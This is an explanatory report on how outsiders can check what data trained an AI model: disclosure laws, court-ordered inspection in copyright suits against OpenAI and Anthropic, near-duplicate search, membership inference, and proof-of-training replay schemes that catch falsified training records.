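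Private citizens can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if the failure to disclose injured them and cost them money. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose its use of copyrighted books, rather than because it used hers. If she won, she could get a court order or her money back, but no penalty. A copyright claim would usually be more attractive.

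That gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. A full and honest summary might give the novelist the evidence she needs for a copyright case, or help someone else bring a privacy claim. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims connected with its training data. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to violate the disclosure law 600,000 times to owe as much. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose to break the law when complying exposes it to greater liability.

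Another California bill, AB 412, would be more useful to the novelist. The version dated 25 February 2025 would let copyright owners consult a list of copyrighted training materials and sue for $1,000 per violation (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill AB412*, 2025). In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged state lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

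### The comparison with food labels

Supporters of training data disclosure often compare it with the nutrition labels on American food. Shen and colleagues argue that those labels are a cautionary example. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48 per cent of products were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, have since stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

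The 1994 result is more than thirty years old and covers only two vitamins, so it is not an error rate for labels in general. The injunction count also leaves out cases that FDA handled with other tools, such as those it settled with a letter.

Food labels are still easier to check than training data disclosures. FDA could find the errors because anybody can buy a carton of juice and have a laboratory measure its vitamin C, but there is no such test for how many copyrighted books went into a finished model. Nutrition labels also have a fixed format that lets shoppers compare two cereals, whereas the difference between "trillions of tokens" and "billions of tokens" in two disclosures would reflect the companies' choice of words more than their data.

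Food companies can sue competitors over misleading claims when regulators don't act. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for allegedly misleading buyers about the pomegranate juice in a drink. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later. An AI company might have a similar motive to challenge a rival, but it would have no equivalent of the laboratory tests used on food, and it might not want a court to examine its own data.

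Shen and colleagues also report that after the United States required food companies to declare sesame, an allergen, more products began to list it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. "May include" works in much the same way for training data. It protects the developer if the data turns out to contain personal information, but customers who want to avoid models trained on it can't identify them.

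## Inspecting the data or testing the model: court-ordered access and statistical tests

A lawsuit can force a developer to reveal far more than a disclosure law does. In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial. This process, called discovery, can include the training data when copyright owners sue an AI company. Most of what outsiders have seen of commercial training data came through discovery. People without a lawsuit can only run statistical tests on the finished model.

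### A computer in a locked room

According to Futurism, the first outsiders to view OpenAI's training data were representatives of a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that they would work in a secure room, on a computer without internet access.

The authors who sued Anthropic negotiated similar rules. Under Gillotte and Nath's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), which lawyers for the two sides submitted to the judge, Anthropic would provide an offline computer at its San Francisco offices or another secure place of its choosing, from 9 to 5 on business days. The computer would have Python, four common packages for analysing data and text, and a file listing the training data's directories. Inspectors could ask for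 more search tools, usually with five days' notice.

The inspectors couldn't bring in phones or cameras, and Anthropic could watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copied anything. Their notes could record which files they had found but not the text. To take an extract away, they had to save it, along with its exact location, in a "Print Request" folder, and Anthropic then had five business days to produce it or object.

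Everything the inspectors saw was confidential, so the public learns what they found only through court filings, which are often redacted. A downstream user therefore learns very little from an inspection. The agreement also left the two sides to negotiate the important question of which data Anthropic would put on the computer.

Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court ordered a developer to hand over a training dataset under a confidential security plan.

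### Two years of searching OpenAI's data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and soon asked it for a complete list of the items in its training datasets. OpenAI instead offered to let the newspaper inspect the pretraining data "that it locates after a reasonable search". This account comes from *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (Lieberman, Crosby, Topic and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers for the Times and other news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for obstructing discovery.

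In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, and proposed that the news organisations search the data themselves in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in one room in San Francisco. Their lawyers and experts flew across the country to use it. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had shut down searches in progress and refused to install some of their software. By 20 November they had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*.

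On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search results on one of the two machines. They recovered most of the data but not its organisation, and Yadav (2024), in *OpenAI’s Shocking Blunder*, reported that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI, however, says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. It also says that no data was lost, because the Times could run the searches again. Either way, the inspectors were keeping their findings on a computer that OpenAI controlled.

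The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The news organisations now allege that OpenAI could have run them from the start. According to Lieberman and colleagues, an OpenAI witness testified in April 2026 about an internal project called Giraffe, which had built tools to search the training data for the plaintiffs' articles. They say OpenAI handed over such searches nine months after telling the court it couldn't make them.

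Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public filing, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the allegation. OpenAI rejects the accusation, replying that the news organisations wanted to "rewrite history" and defending the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

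The news organisations also wanted records of ChatGPT's conversations, to see how often it repeated their articles. They spent months trying to get one set of 78 million conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI replied that the set had been, for over a year, on the machine used to inspect training data. The news organisations' lawyers say this makes no sense. If OpenAI is right, a team of experts had access to the set for over a year without recognising it.

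Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers claimed rights in 10.8 million works. By early November the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission.

### Seven million pirated books

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but he let the authors who had sued Anthropic pursue their claim that it had downloaded pirated copies. That claim was simpler to prove because the authors only had to show which files Anthropic had taken, not what any model had learned from them.

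Court documents showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, partly to use as training data, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The files had catalogue data, including ISBNs, which the authors' lawyers could match with copyright registrations. The final list had only 482,460 works because, according to Publishers Weekly, many files were duplicates or weren't books, and many titles had no copyright registration. Alsup left out a third pirated collection, Books3, because its catalogue data was too poor to identify the titles reliably.

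The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each listed work, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors keep the right to sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. Their lawyers had worked about 22,500 hours by December 2025 and asked for almost $3 million in expenses. Inspecting data accounted for only part of those figures, but few individual writers could pay for even a small fraction of the total.

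### Searching ten billion documents

An inspector checking which of the publishers' 10.8 million works are in a collection of ten billion documents would need 108 quadrillion comparisons to check every work against every document. At a million comparisons a second, this would take about 3,400 years.

The inspector can avoid this by building an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the documents containing each word or phrase. A search for "nytimes.com" or a reporter's name then takes seconds. Keyword searches are a good start, but they miss articles whose web address and byline the developer removed while cleaning the text. They also return other people's pages that only mention the Times.

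Near-duplicate search compares the texts themselves. A program splits each text into overlapping runs of words, and measures the similarity of two texts as the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Take these two sentences and runs of three words:

The mayor resigned on Tuesday after a vote

The mayor resigned on Monday after a vote

Each sentence has six runs, and they share three ("the mayor resigned", "mayor resigned on" and "after a vote"). Together they have nine different runs, so the similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. The same one-word change in an 800-word article would leave a similarity of 0.99. Near-duplicate search is therefore much better at finding long texts than short ones.

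MinHash makes the comparison fast enough for huge collections. The program hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct run in two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest value across both, and both documents have that value only if they share the run that produced it. The chance that their smallest values match therefore equals their similarity. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. At eight bytes a number, the signatures for ten billion documents take up 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

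The program still has to avoid comparing every pair of signatures. It can cut each signature into 20 groups of five numbers and use an index to find documents that agree on all five numbers in at least one group. If two documents have similarity *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰:

| Similarity of the two texts | Chance that the program flags the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
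| 0.8 | More than 99.9% |

The inspector then reads or compares only the flagged pairs. This makes it practical to search a commercial training set for copies of known works, if the developer allows the software and enough computing power in the room. The method will miss paraphrases and translations, which share few runs of words with the original. It can also miss a short quotation in a long document, because most of the document's runs come from elsewhere.

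### What a clean sample shows

An inspector can search a training set only if they know what to search for. An inspector who wants to know whether it contains private medical records, but has no list of those records, can read a random sample of documents instead.

Say a share *p* of the documents are bad, in whatever sense the inspector cares about. One random document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the inspector finds nothing bad, the largest share that is still reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a clean sample 5 per cent of the time:

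(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an inspector checks *n* documents and all are clean, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true share of problem documents is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 30,000 clean documents, the limit is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. If the dataset has ten billion documents, the sample can't rule out a million medical records. At a minute per document, one person would need 500 hours to read the sample. To bring the limit down to 1,000 records, the inspector would need 30 million clean documents, or about 250 years of full-time reading. Software could read them faster, but it makes mistakes. If the software or a human reader misses half of the medical records, the limit doubles.

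How the inspector draws the sample also matters. If the ten billion documents contain 10 trillion tokens and include 50,000 pirated books, only one document in 200,000 is a pirated book, so a random sample of 30,000 documents has an 86 per cent chance of containing none. Sampling by token works better because books are long. At 130,000 tokens each, the pirated books hold 6.5 billion tokens, so if the inspector picked 30,000 random tokens and looked up the document each came from, about 20 would lead to a pirated book. Checking the list of folders might be faster than either method.

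### Membership inference, step by step

An outsider who can't inspect the training data can test the model. Membership inference relies on training to lower a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so the loss should be lower on a training text than on a similar text that wasn't in the training data.

The tester runs the text through the model and calculates the average loss per token. A low loss alone proves little, because any decent model finds a common phrase like "happy birthday to you" easy to predict. The tester therefore runs the same text through a second model, the reference, which didn't train on it, and subtracts:

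score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

If the tested model has a loss of 2.1 on a newspaper article and the reference model has 2.6, the score is −0.5, which suggests that the tested model was trained on the article. The tester needs a cut-off below which a text is classed as training data. The tester can set it by scoring many texts that the model certainly didn't train on and choosing a value that only 1 per cent of them fall below. That 1 per cent is the test's false positive rate. The share of training texts that fall below the cut-off is the test's detection rate.

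The method has performed poorly on large language models when used to test for single texts. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues gave it close to ideal conditions by training many models of their own, with up to a billion weights, on different parts of a large web dataset, so that they could compare models trained on a text with models that weren't. In practical settings, the method still gave a used text a more suspicious score than an unused one less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Training uses so many texts, most of them only a few times, that each has very little effect on the model.

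Commercial models are much larger, so that figure doesn't transfer directly to them. Outsiders also have a harder time testing them, because many services don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, and they can't retrain the model. Shen and colleagues add that the same content often appears in several sources, which makes the results harder to interpret. If fifty websites copied a newspaper's article, a positive test can't show that the developer took it from the newspaper.

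### The missing control group

The proper control for a membership test is the same model trained on the same data without the text being tested. This would show how well the model could predict the text from the rest of its training data. Building such a control for a leading commercial model would require repeating a very expensive training run.

Testers use substitutes, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a newspaper tests its articles from 2022 against its articles from 2026, which the model can't have been trained on. The model would predict the newer articles less accurately because they contain new names and events. Even if the model had never trained on the newspaper, the test would mistake this difference in date for evidence that it had trained on the 2022 articles.

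An experiment by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, shows the opposite error. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on about 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors from an online clinic, and imagined a dishonest developer who claims to have used only artificial conversations written by ChatGPT. The clinic's conversations scored 0.411 on average when the developer had paraphrased them before training, against 0.115 for the ChatGPT conversations. A lower score should mean that the model has seen the text, so the test pointed to the wrong dataset. Huang and colleagues explain that the artificial conversations were simpler, which made them easier for the model to predict even if it hadn't seen them.

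A publisher can create a real control group for future texts. It generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random to hide in its web pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model was not trained on the published string, that string has only a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The lowest loss is therefore sound evidence of training, because the publisher picked the string at random. But the developer may filter out such strings, or the model may not learn one that appears only once in its training data. The method also cannot detect copying that happened before the publisher added the string.

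### Tests on whole datasets

Weak signals from many texts can provide strong evidence together. Suppose a newspaper pairs each of 1,000 published articles with an unpublished draft of the same kind, and the model predicts the published one better in 55 per cent of pairs. The result for any single pair would mean almost nothing. But if the model had seen none of the articles, a result of 550 or more out of 1,000 would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000. This approach, often called dataset inference, tests whether the developer used the collection as a whole rather than identifying individual texts.

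The test still needs a fair comparison. If editors polished the published articles but left the drafts rough, the model might assign higher probability to the published ones for that reason alone. A larger sample makes this problem worse, because even a small difference in style can then produce a statistically significant result.

Huang and colleagues developed a test of whole datasets that doesn't need the model's probabilities. The auditor has the model generate text and measures how closely the output matches the clinic's data in meaning and word choice, compared with data from an independent source. In their experiments, words typical of the clinic's conversations, such as "query" and "consult", kept appearing in the output after the developer had paraphrased the data, and also when the developer trained a second model to imitate the first. They report that the method consistently beat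 existing tests on medical and legal data.

This is promising for a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning a model on the company's customer records. It would probably be much less useful against a general model trained on trillions of tokens, where one clinic's phrasing would be hard to detect among millions of other sources. The result also depends on the comparison data being independent, since another clinic whose doctors write the same way could be mistaken for the source. Huang and colleagues warn that the same technique could help attackers extract private information from a model.

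### How many flagged documents were really used

Even a test with a known error rate can mislead if the developer used few of the documents. Imagine that a group of publishers tests 1,000,000 documents, of which the developer used 10,000. The test finds 20 per cent of the used documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 9,900 | 11,900 |
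| Not flagged | 8,000 | 980,100 | 988,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,900 flagged documents, 2,000 (17 per cent) were in the training data, so a novelist whose book is flagged would probably be wrong to conclude that the developer used it. European pharmacists have the same problem with alerts about fake medicine.

A flagged document is more likely to have been used in training if there is already good reason to suspect the developer. If the developer had used half of the documents, the same test would flag 105,000, and 95 per cent of those flags would be correct. Membership inference is therefore most useful as support for other evidence, such as a record of the download.

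A negative result is even less informative. It lowers the chance that the developer used a given document from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, so a developer could hardly rely on it to show that it had left the document out.

### Whether the data in the room is the data in the model

Inspection is a good way to show that a training set includes a particular work. If an expert finds a newspaper article and records the file and line, the other side's expert can open the same file and check. The newspaper still has to show that the developer trained on that file, but it can question the developer's engineers about this under oath.

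A court may not resolve a claim that data was excluded from training, however. In its settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from one of the authors' law firms, says that the company "certifies" this. The statement is much more specific than anything in Anthropic's public summaries, and a company has strong reasons not to lie in an agreement that a court will review. But the court quoted the statement as Anthropic's own and didn't rule on whether it was true.

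The wording also doesn't cover models that Anthropic built only for research. And it doesn't mean that the books themselves were absent from the training data, because Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of books, and some were probably the same titles.

An inspector could test the statement by running a near-duplicate search for the pirated files. Small differences between a pirated file and a scan of the same book, such as typing errors or missing pages, might show which copy Anthropic had used. As with any exclusion claim, finding nothing would support the statement only if the inspection computer held all the training data for every commercial model. Neither Anthropic's inspection rules nor OpenAI's offer guaranteed that, so the inspector would need separate evidence of which files were used in the training runs.

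## Checking a training run by records and partial reruns

An inspector who finds a book in a developer's files still has to show that a training run used it. The developer can provide evidence of this by recording the run in detail and letting someone repeat parts of it. Training with the same starting weights, the same settings, and the same data in the same order produces almost exactly the same weights. If the record lists the wrong data for part of the run, repeating that part will normally produce different weights from those recorded.

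According to Choi and colleagues, a government that audited every training run by repeating it in full would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch a false record by checking only a small part of a run.

### From ownership disputes to training data

Berghoff (2020), then at Germany's federal IT security office, described an early version of the idea in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. The developer puts the settings, the hashes of the data, the data order and a series of checkpoints into a Merkle tree and signs the root. The verifier then reruns some of the intervals between checkpoints. The developer must not know in advance which ones the verifier will pick. By Berghoff's formula, if five of a run's 2,500 intervals are false, a verifier who reruns 50 intervals will miss all five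 about 90 per cent of the time.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed Proof-of-Learning, the better-known predecessor of today's systems, to settle who had trained a model. If a thief publishes a stolen model, only the real owner can produce the record of its training. A company that pays others to do part of its training could also use such records to check that they did the work.

The record contains the weights at regular intervals, the data items used in each interval, hashes of those items, and the training settings. To save effort, the verifier reruns only the intervals in which the weights changed most. It accepts an interval if the rerun ends within a set distance of the recorded weights. This tolerance is necessary because processors round numbers slightly differently, so rerunning even an accurately recorded interval produces slightly different weights.

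Saving checkpoints requires a lot of storage. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,000 checkpoints take up 16 terabytes, not counting the extra values the training algorithm needs to resume from each one.

Other researchers soon showed that early schemes of this kind could accept false transcripts. Proof-of-Learning also assumed that a cheater would want to spend less than the honest owner had. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explained that a regulator faces a harder problem, because a developer with something to hide already has the true record and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to produce a convincing false one.

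Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied this problem in 2023, calling it Proof-of-Training-Data. Both schemes are now historical, but current systems still build on their combination of checkpoints and replay.

### The 2023 definition in symbols

Let *D*\* be the data that the developer really used, *M*\* the settings, *J*\* the checkpoints and *W*\* the final weights. The verifier's test *V* gives 1 if it accepts a transcript and 0 if it rejects it. The definition has two conditions:

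Pr[*V*(*D*\*, *M*\*, *J*\*, *W*\*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr[*V*(*D*, *M*, *J*, *W*\*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂, whenever *D* ≠ *D*\*

In the first line, δ₁ is the largest acceptable risk of rejecting an honest developer. If it were 1 per cent, a regulator that audited 100 honest developers could expect to wrongly accuse about one. In the second line, δ₂ is the largest acceptable risk of accepting a false transcript, and this limit applies to every false transcript that an adversary could feasibly compute. *W*\* appears in both lines because a dishonest developer has to claim that the wrong data produced the real model.

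Choi and colleagues offer practical tests that catch the kinds of false transcript known at the time. They call these tests an opening proposal and don't prove that any test meets this standard.

### A random seed that depends on the data

Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. Software derives both from a number called a seed. If developers could choose these freely after the event, they would have much more room to fit a false account to a finished model. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the seed *s* from the dataset:

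*s* = H(H(*d*₁) + H(*d*₂) + … + H(*d*ₐ) + *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items in the dataset, H is a hash function and "+" again means joining values end to end. The developer picks the short number *r*, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known software then turns *s* into the starting weights and the data order.

Changing one comma in one document completely changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and data order. A verifier with the document hashes can recalculate the seed and check that the first checkpoint matches. A developer who declares a different dataset after training would need checkpoints that fit a different starting point and data order. The rule also stops a developer from starting with an older model's weights and presenting them as random.

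The last items in the shuffled order form the validation set, a sample of text that the model does not train on.

### Testing whether a checkpoint has just seen its data

The checkpoints divide the run into segments. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage for a data item *d* and a checkpoint *W* as follows:

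memorization(*d*, *W*) = average loss on the validation set − loss on *d*

Suppose that checkpoint 6 has a loss of 3.2 on both the validation set and a passage that the developer says it used in segment 7, so the passage's memorization is zero. If checkpoint 7 has a loss of 3.1 on the validation set and 2.9 on the passage, memorization has risen to 0.2, as it should if the model trained on the passage between the two checkpoints.

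This is a form of membership inference, but the verifier has two advantages over an outsider who tests a finished model. The verifier can compare the model immediately before and after the passage was supposedly used. It also has a proper control group, because the validation set is a random sample of the same dataset.

The result for one passage may still be due to chance, so the verifier tests many. For example, it might compare the rise in memorization for each of 100 passages from a segment with the median rise for all the training data. If the developer has declared the wrong data for the segment, about 50 of the passages should be above the median. Chance alone would put 70 or more above it about four times in 100,000.

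The verifier selects for replay the segments that fail this test, along with any in which the weights moved unusually far or the validation loss jumped. It adds some segments at random, because if a developer had used undeclared data in every segment, none would stand out. It then reruns each selected segment from the checkpoint before it and measures how far the result is from the next recorded checkpoint. If the gap is larger than hardware noise can explain, the transcript is probably false.

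### The GPT-2 experiment

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the 18,000-update run into 18 segments of almost 500 million tokens each. On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern was still visible when they tested only 1 per cent of the data.

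The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of public models whose exact data order is known. It was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. In the smallest model, it faded towards the end of training.

The tests were good at catching developers who claimed to have trained on data they had left out. They could distinguish an honest segment from one that omitted as little as 5 per cent of the declared text.

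Undeclared additions matter more for an exclusion claim, but the memorization test didn't detect them, because verifiers can't test a model's memory of passages they don't know about. Replay did detect them. In one experiment, the researchers added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, equivalent to about 190 books of 130,000 tokens each. The rerun, which used only the declared data, ended further from the recorded checkpoint than honest reruns did.

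Choi and colleagues estimate the added computation at 1.3 per cent of the original training. The verifier calculates losses for four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%. The estimate doesn't include replay. Rerunning one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6 per cent.

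According to the paper, the method can't detect small additions of data, so it "cannot yet detect copyright violations", and it would also miss a modest amount of undeclared data confined to a few segments. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Those answers and scores don't exist until the run is under way, so the developer can't use them to calculate a seed beforehand. This is a serious gap for chatbots, whose developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining.

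The developer also has to give the verifier its data, weights and code. Shavit suggests that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, then later load the real files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn only whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests. Somebody would have to build and maintain the cluster, with hardware similar enough to the developer's to reproduce its results.

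### Training Witnesses: a record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that records individual updates, so it doesn't have to reconstruct long segments afterwards. The system is mainly meant to help researchers trust one another's results, for instance by showing that a model wasn't trained on the questions used to test it. A regulator could use the same evidence.

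A recording program runs on the developer's computers alongside the training software. At each update, it records a hash of the data, a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and similar values for the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to choose its next step). Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, and the program signs each record with a single-use key, so any later change will be detectable.

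Once the program has fixed the values for an update, it calculates a random-looking number from them. If the number falls in the lowest 1 per cent of the possible range, the program immediately repeats the update with the declared training code and compares the results. The developer can't know which updates the program will repeat before committing to their contents.

Hashing billions of weights at every update would slow training, so the program uses a much smaller fingerprint. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrow table of random numbers and hashes the result. For example, the multiplication might reduce a row of 4,000 weights to 40 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that changing 40 or fewer weights in that row always changes at least one of those numbers, and therefore the fingerprint, at least in exact arithmetic.

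The program also records a short hash for every sequence of tokens of a certain length. To check whether the training data contained a paragraph, a verifier hashes the paragraph the same way and searches the record. Unlike a hash of the whole file, this still works if the rest of the document has changed, but it can't find a paraphrase.

The verifier checks the signatures and links, confirms that the repeated updates matched, and compares the finished model's fingerprint with the record. This doesn't require rerunning any training, and one ordinary processor core can do it while the record streams in, without storing all of it.

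### What replaying 1 per cent catches

Suppose that a developer gives false data for *k* updates, and that each update has an independent chance *p* of being replayed. The chance that replay misses one false update is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching the developer is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 1 per cent replay, *p* is 0.01. One false update has a 1 per cent chance of exposure. For 100 false updates the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and for 459 it reaches 99 per cent. More replay helps a great deal:

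| Share of updates replayed | One false update | 10 false updates | 100 false updates | False updates needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 459 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | 44 |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. A verifier who replays 1 per cent of the updates has a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 459 of them, whether the run has 10,000 updates or a million. In the million-update run, the falsified updates would be fewer than one in 2,000, but the verifier would have to replay 10,000 updates instead of 100.

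Replay is much better at detecting large collections than single works. In the GPT-2 experiment, each update used about half a million tokens. A dissertation the length of Mestre's would fit into one update, so if the developer used it once, replaying 1 per cent of the updates would miss it 99 times out of 100. A million undeclared books would fill about 260,000 updates of that size, and the chance of missing them all would be practically zero.

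The arithmetic also assumes that replaying a false update always exposes it. This fits the alterations that the researchers tested, but Liu and Sharma's formal proof guarantees less. In the worst case, an altered update leaves the weight fingerprint unchanged. The proof then assumes only that the replay checks one weight at random, which exposes the change only if that weight was affected. In a model with billions of weights, the guaranteed chance of detecting one such update could be far below 1 per cent.

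### Tests and assumptions

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, training the largest model took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. The training was split between two processors, and the program could do some of its copying while they waited for data from each other. These figures may not hold for a run on thousands of processors, which nobody has tried.

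To test the program, the researchers replaced, added or removed training sequences. It caught the changes about as often as theory predicted, and caught additions much more reliably than the memorization test from 2023 did. But the researchers had spread the changes evenly over the run. Concentrating the same amount of undeclared text in fewer updates would leave fewer chances to catch it, so these results don't show how the program would perform against a developer who is trying to avoid detection.

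The most important assumption is that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate the recording program. The developer controls the computers, the data and the training software, and might want the program to sign a false record, so Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its secret keys. If the assumption fails, a consistent record could describe a run that never happened.

The scrambled program had no professional security audit. An AI coding agent running on the model Kimi K3 was asked to take it apart and produce a valid record that left out some of the training data, and had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the program is secure, since a company with a lot to hide could assign a team of specialists to the task for months. The paper also describes a stricter design that replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof, and a protected chip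 could do a similar job, but each has its own drawbacks and assumptions.

The verifier must also register every run in advance and count abandoned runs as failures. Otherwise, a developer could keep restarting until the random checks missed the false updates. The verifier needs the starting weights too, because the record begins with them. The record can't show what data went into those weights, which matters whenever a developer fine-tunes an existing model. Jia and colleagues had already proposed that a model's starting weights should come with their own proof, and so on back to a random start. If any earlier developer in that chain kept no record, nobody can supply the missing proof later.

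### Exact reruns and their cost

A tolerance for hardware noise makes replay less precise, because a change to the data that moves the weights by less than the tolerance will go undetected. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which a committee reruns part of the training, then compares the gradients at the end point it reached with those at the recorded end point. Gradients give the direction in which the next update would move the weights. Another solution is to remove the noise, so that any difference counts as a failure.

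Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) take the second approach in *ReplayAudit*, which is meant for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. Their method makes the processor do its calculations in a fixed order and saves everything needed to resume training. When they reran 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, every step matched the original to the last bit. The verifier needs the same type of processor and the same software as the original run. For the 7-billion-weight models, the fixed order and record-keeping made training 13 to 50 per cent slower, with the largest slowdown on long texts.

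In their main demonstration, the training provider saved a checkpoint every five steps in a 100-step run. The researchers planted two false reports and one skipped update. After the provider sealed its records, the verifier drew ten steps at random. It rejected the run when it reached step 35, which had one of the false reports.

By that point the verifier had examined eight of its ten steps but had rerun 34 steps, because each check has to start from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. A verifier who checks 10 per cent of the steps may therefore do much more than 10 per cent of the work. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce this work but use more storage. The Training Witnesses program avoids most of the problem by repeating an update while the necessary values are still available.

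*SciCheck* (2026) limits the storage required. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer commits to its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. The verifier then chooses segments using a random value that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The developer keeps the chosen segments and can delete the rest.

Verifiers can also try to save work by choosing steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues tested giving priority to steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. When the provider had used the wrong learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) in five steps, the verifier needed 12 checks instead of 37 for a 90 per cent chance of picking one of the five, and the audit took about half as long. When the provider had skipped five updates, none of them ranked among the most unusual steps.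 The verifier needed 46 checks, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than one that chose steps purely at random. In both cases the researchers set the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't have. Random checks are slower in some cases, but their detection rate doesn't depend on guessing the kind of violation.

### Which regulatory questions replay can answer

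| Question | What records and replay can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did this dataset produce this model? | Large differences between declared and actual data are very likely to come to light | A few undeclared items |
| How much data did the developer use? | Whether the declared total is roughly right | Data behind any earlier model it started from |
| Did the developer use a particular text? | Yes, if the text is in a record that passes the checks | Paraphrases and translations |
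| Did it leave a particular text out? | The declared data doesn't contain the text | One undeclared use of the text |
| Did it have permission to use the data? | Nothing | Licences and consent |
| Is this the model that customers use? | Whether a set of weights matches the record | Which weights the company's service runs |

Replay would be most useful for checking the totals and broad categories that developers must report under disclosure laws. A regulator with a reliable record could check the size range that a developer ticked on the EU's form and calculate what share of the text came from each source. With access to the text itself, the regulator could also search for user chats if the developer had ticked "No" to training on them.

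Berghoff stresses that verifying a training run shows only that the developer used the data it provided, so someone still has to examine the data for malicious or otherwise unsuitable material.

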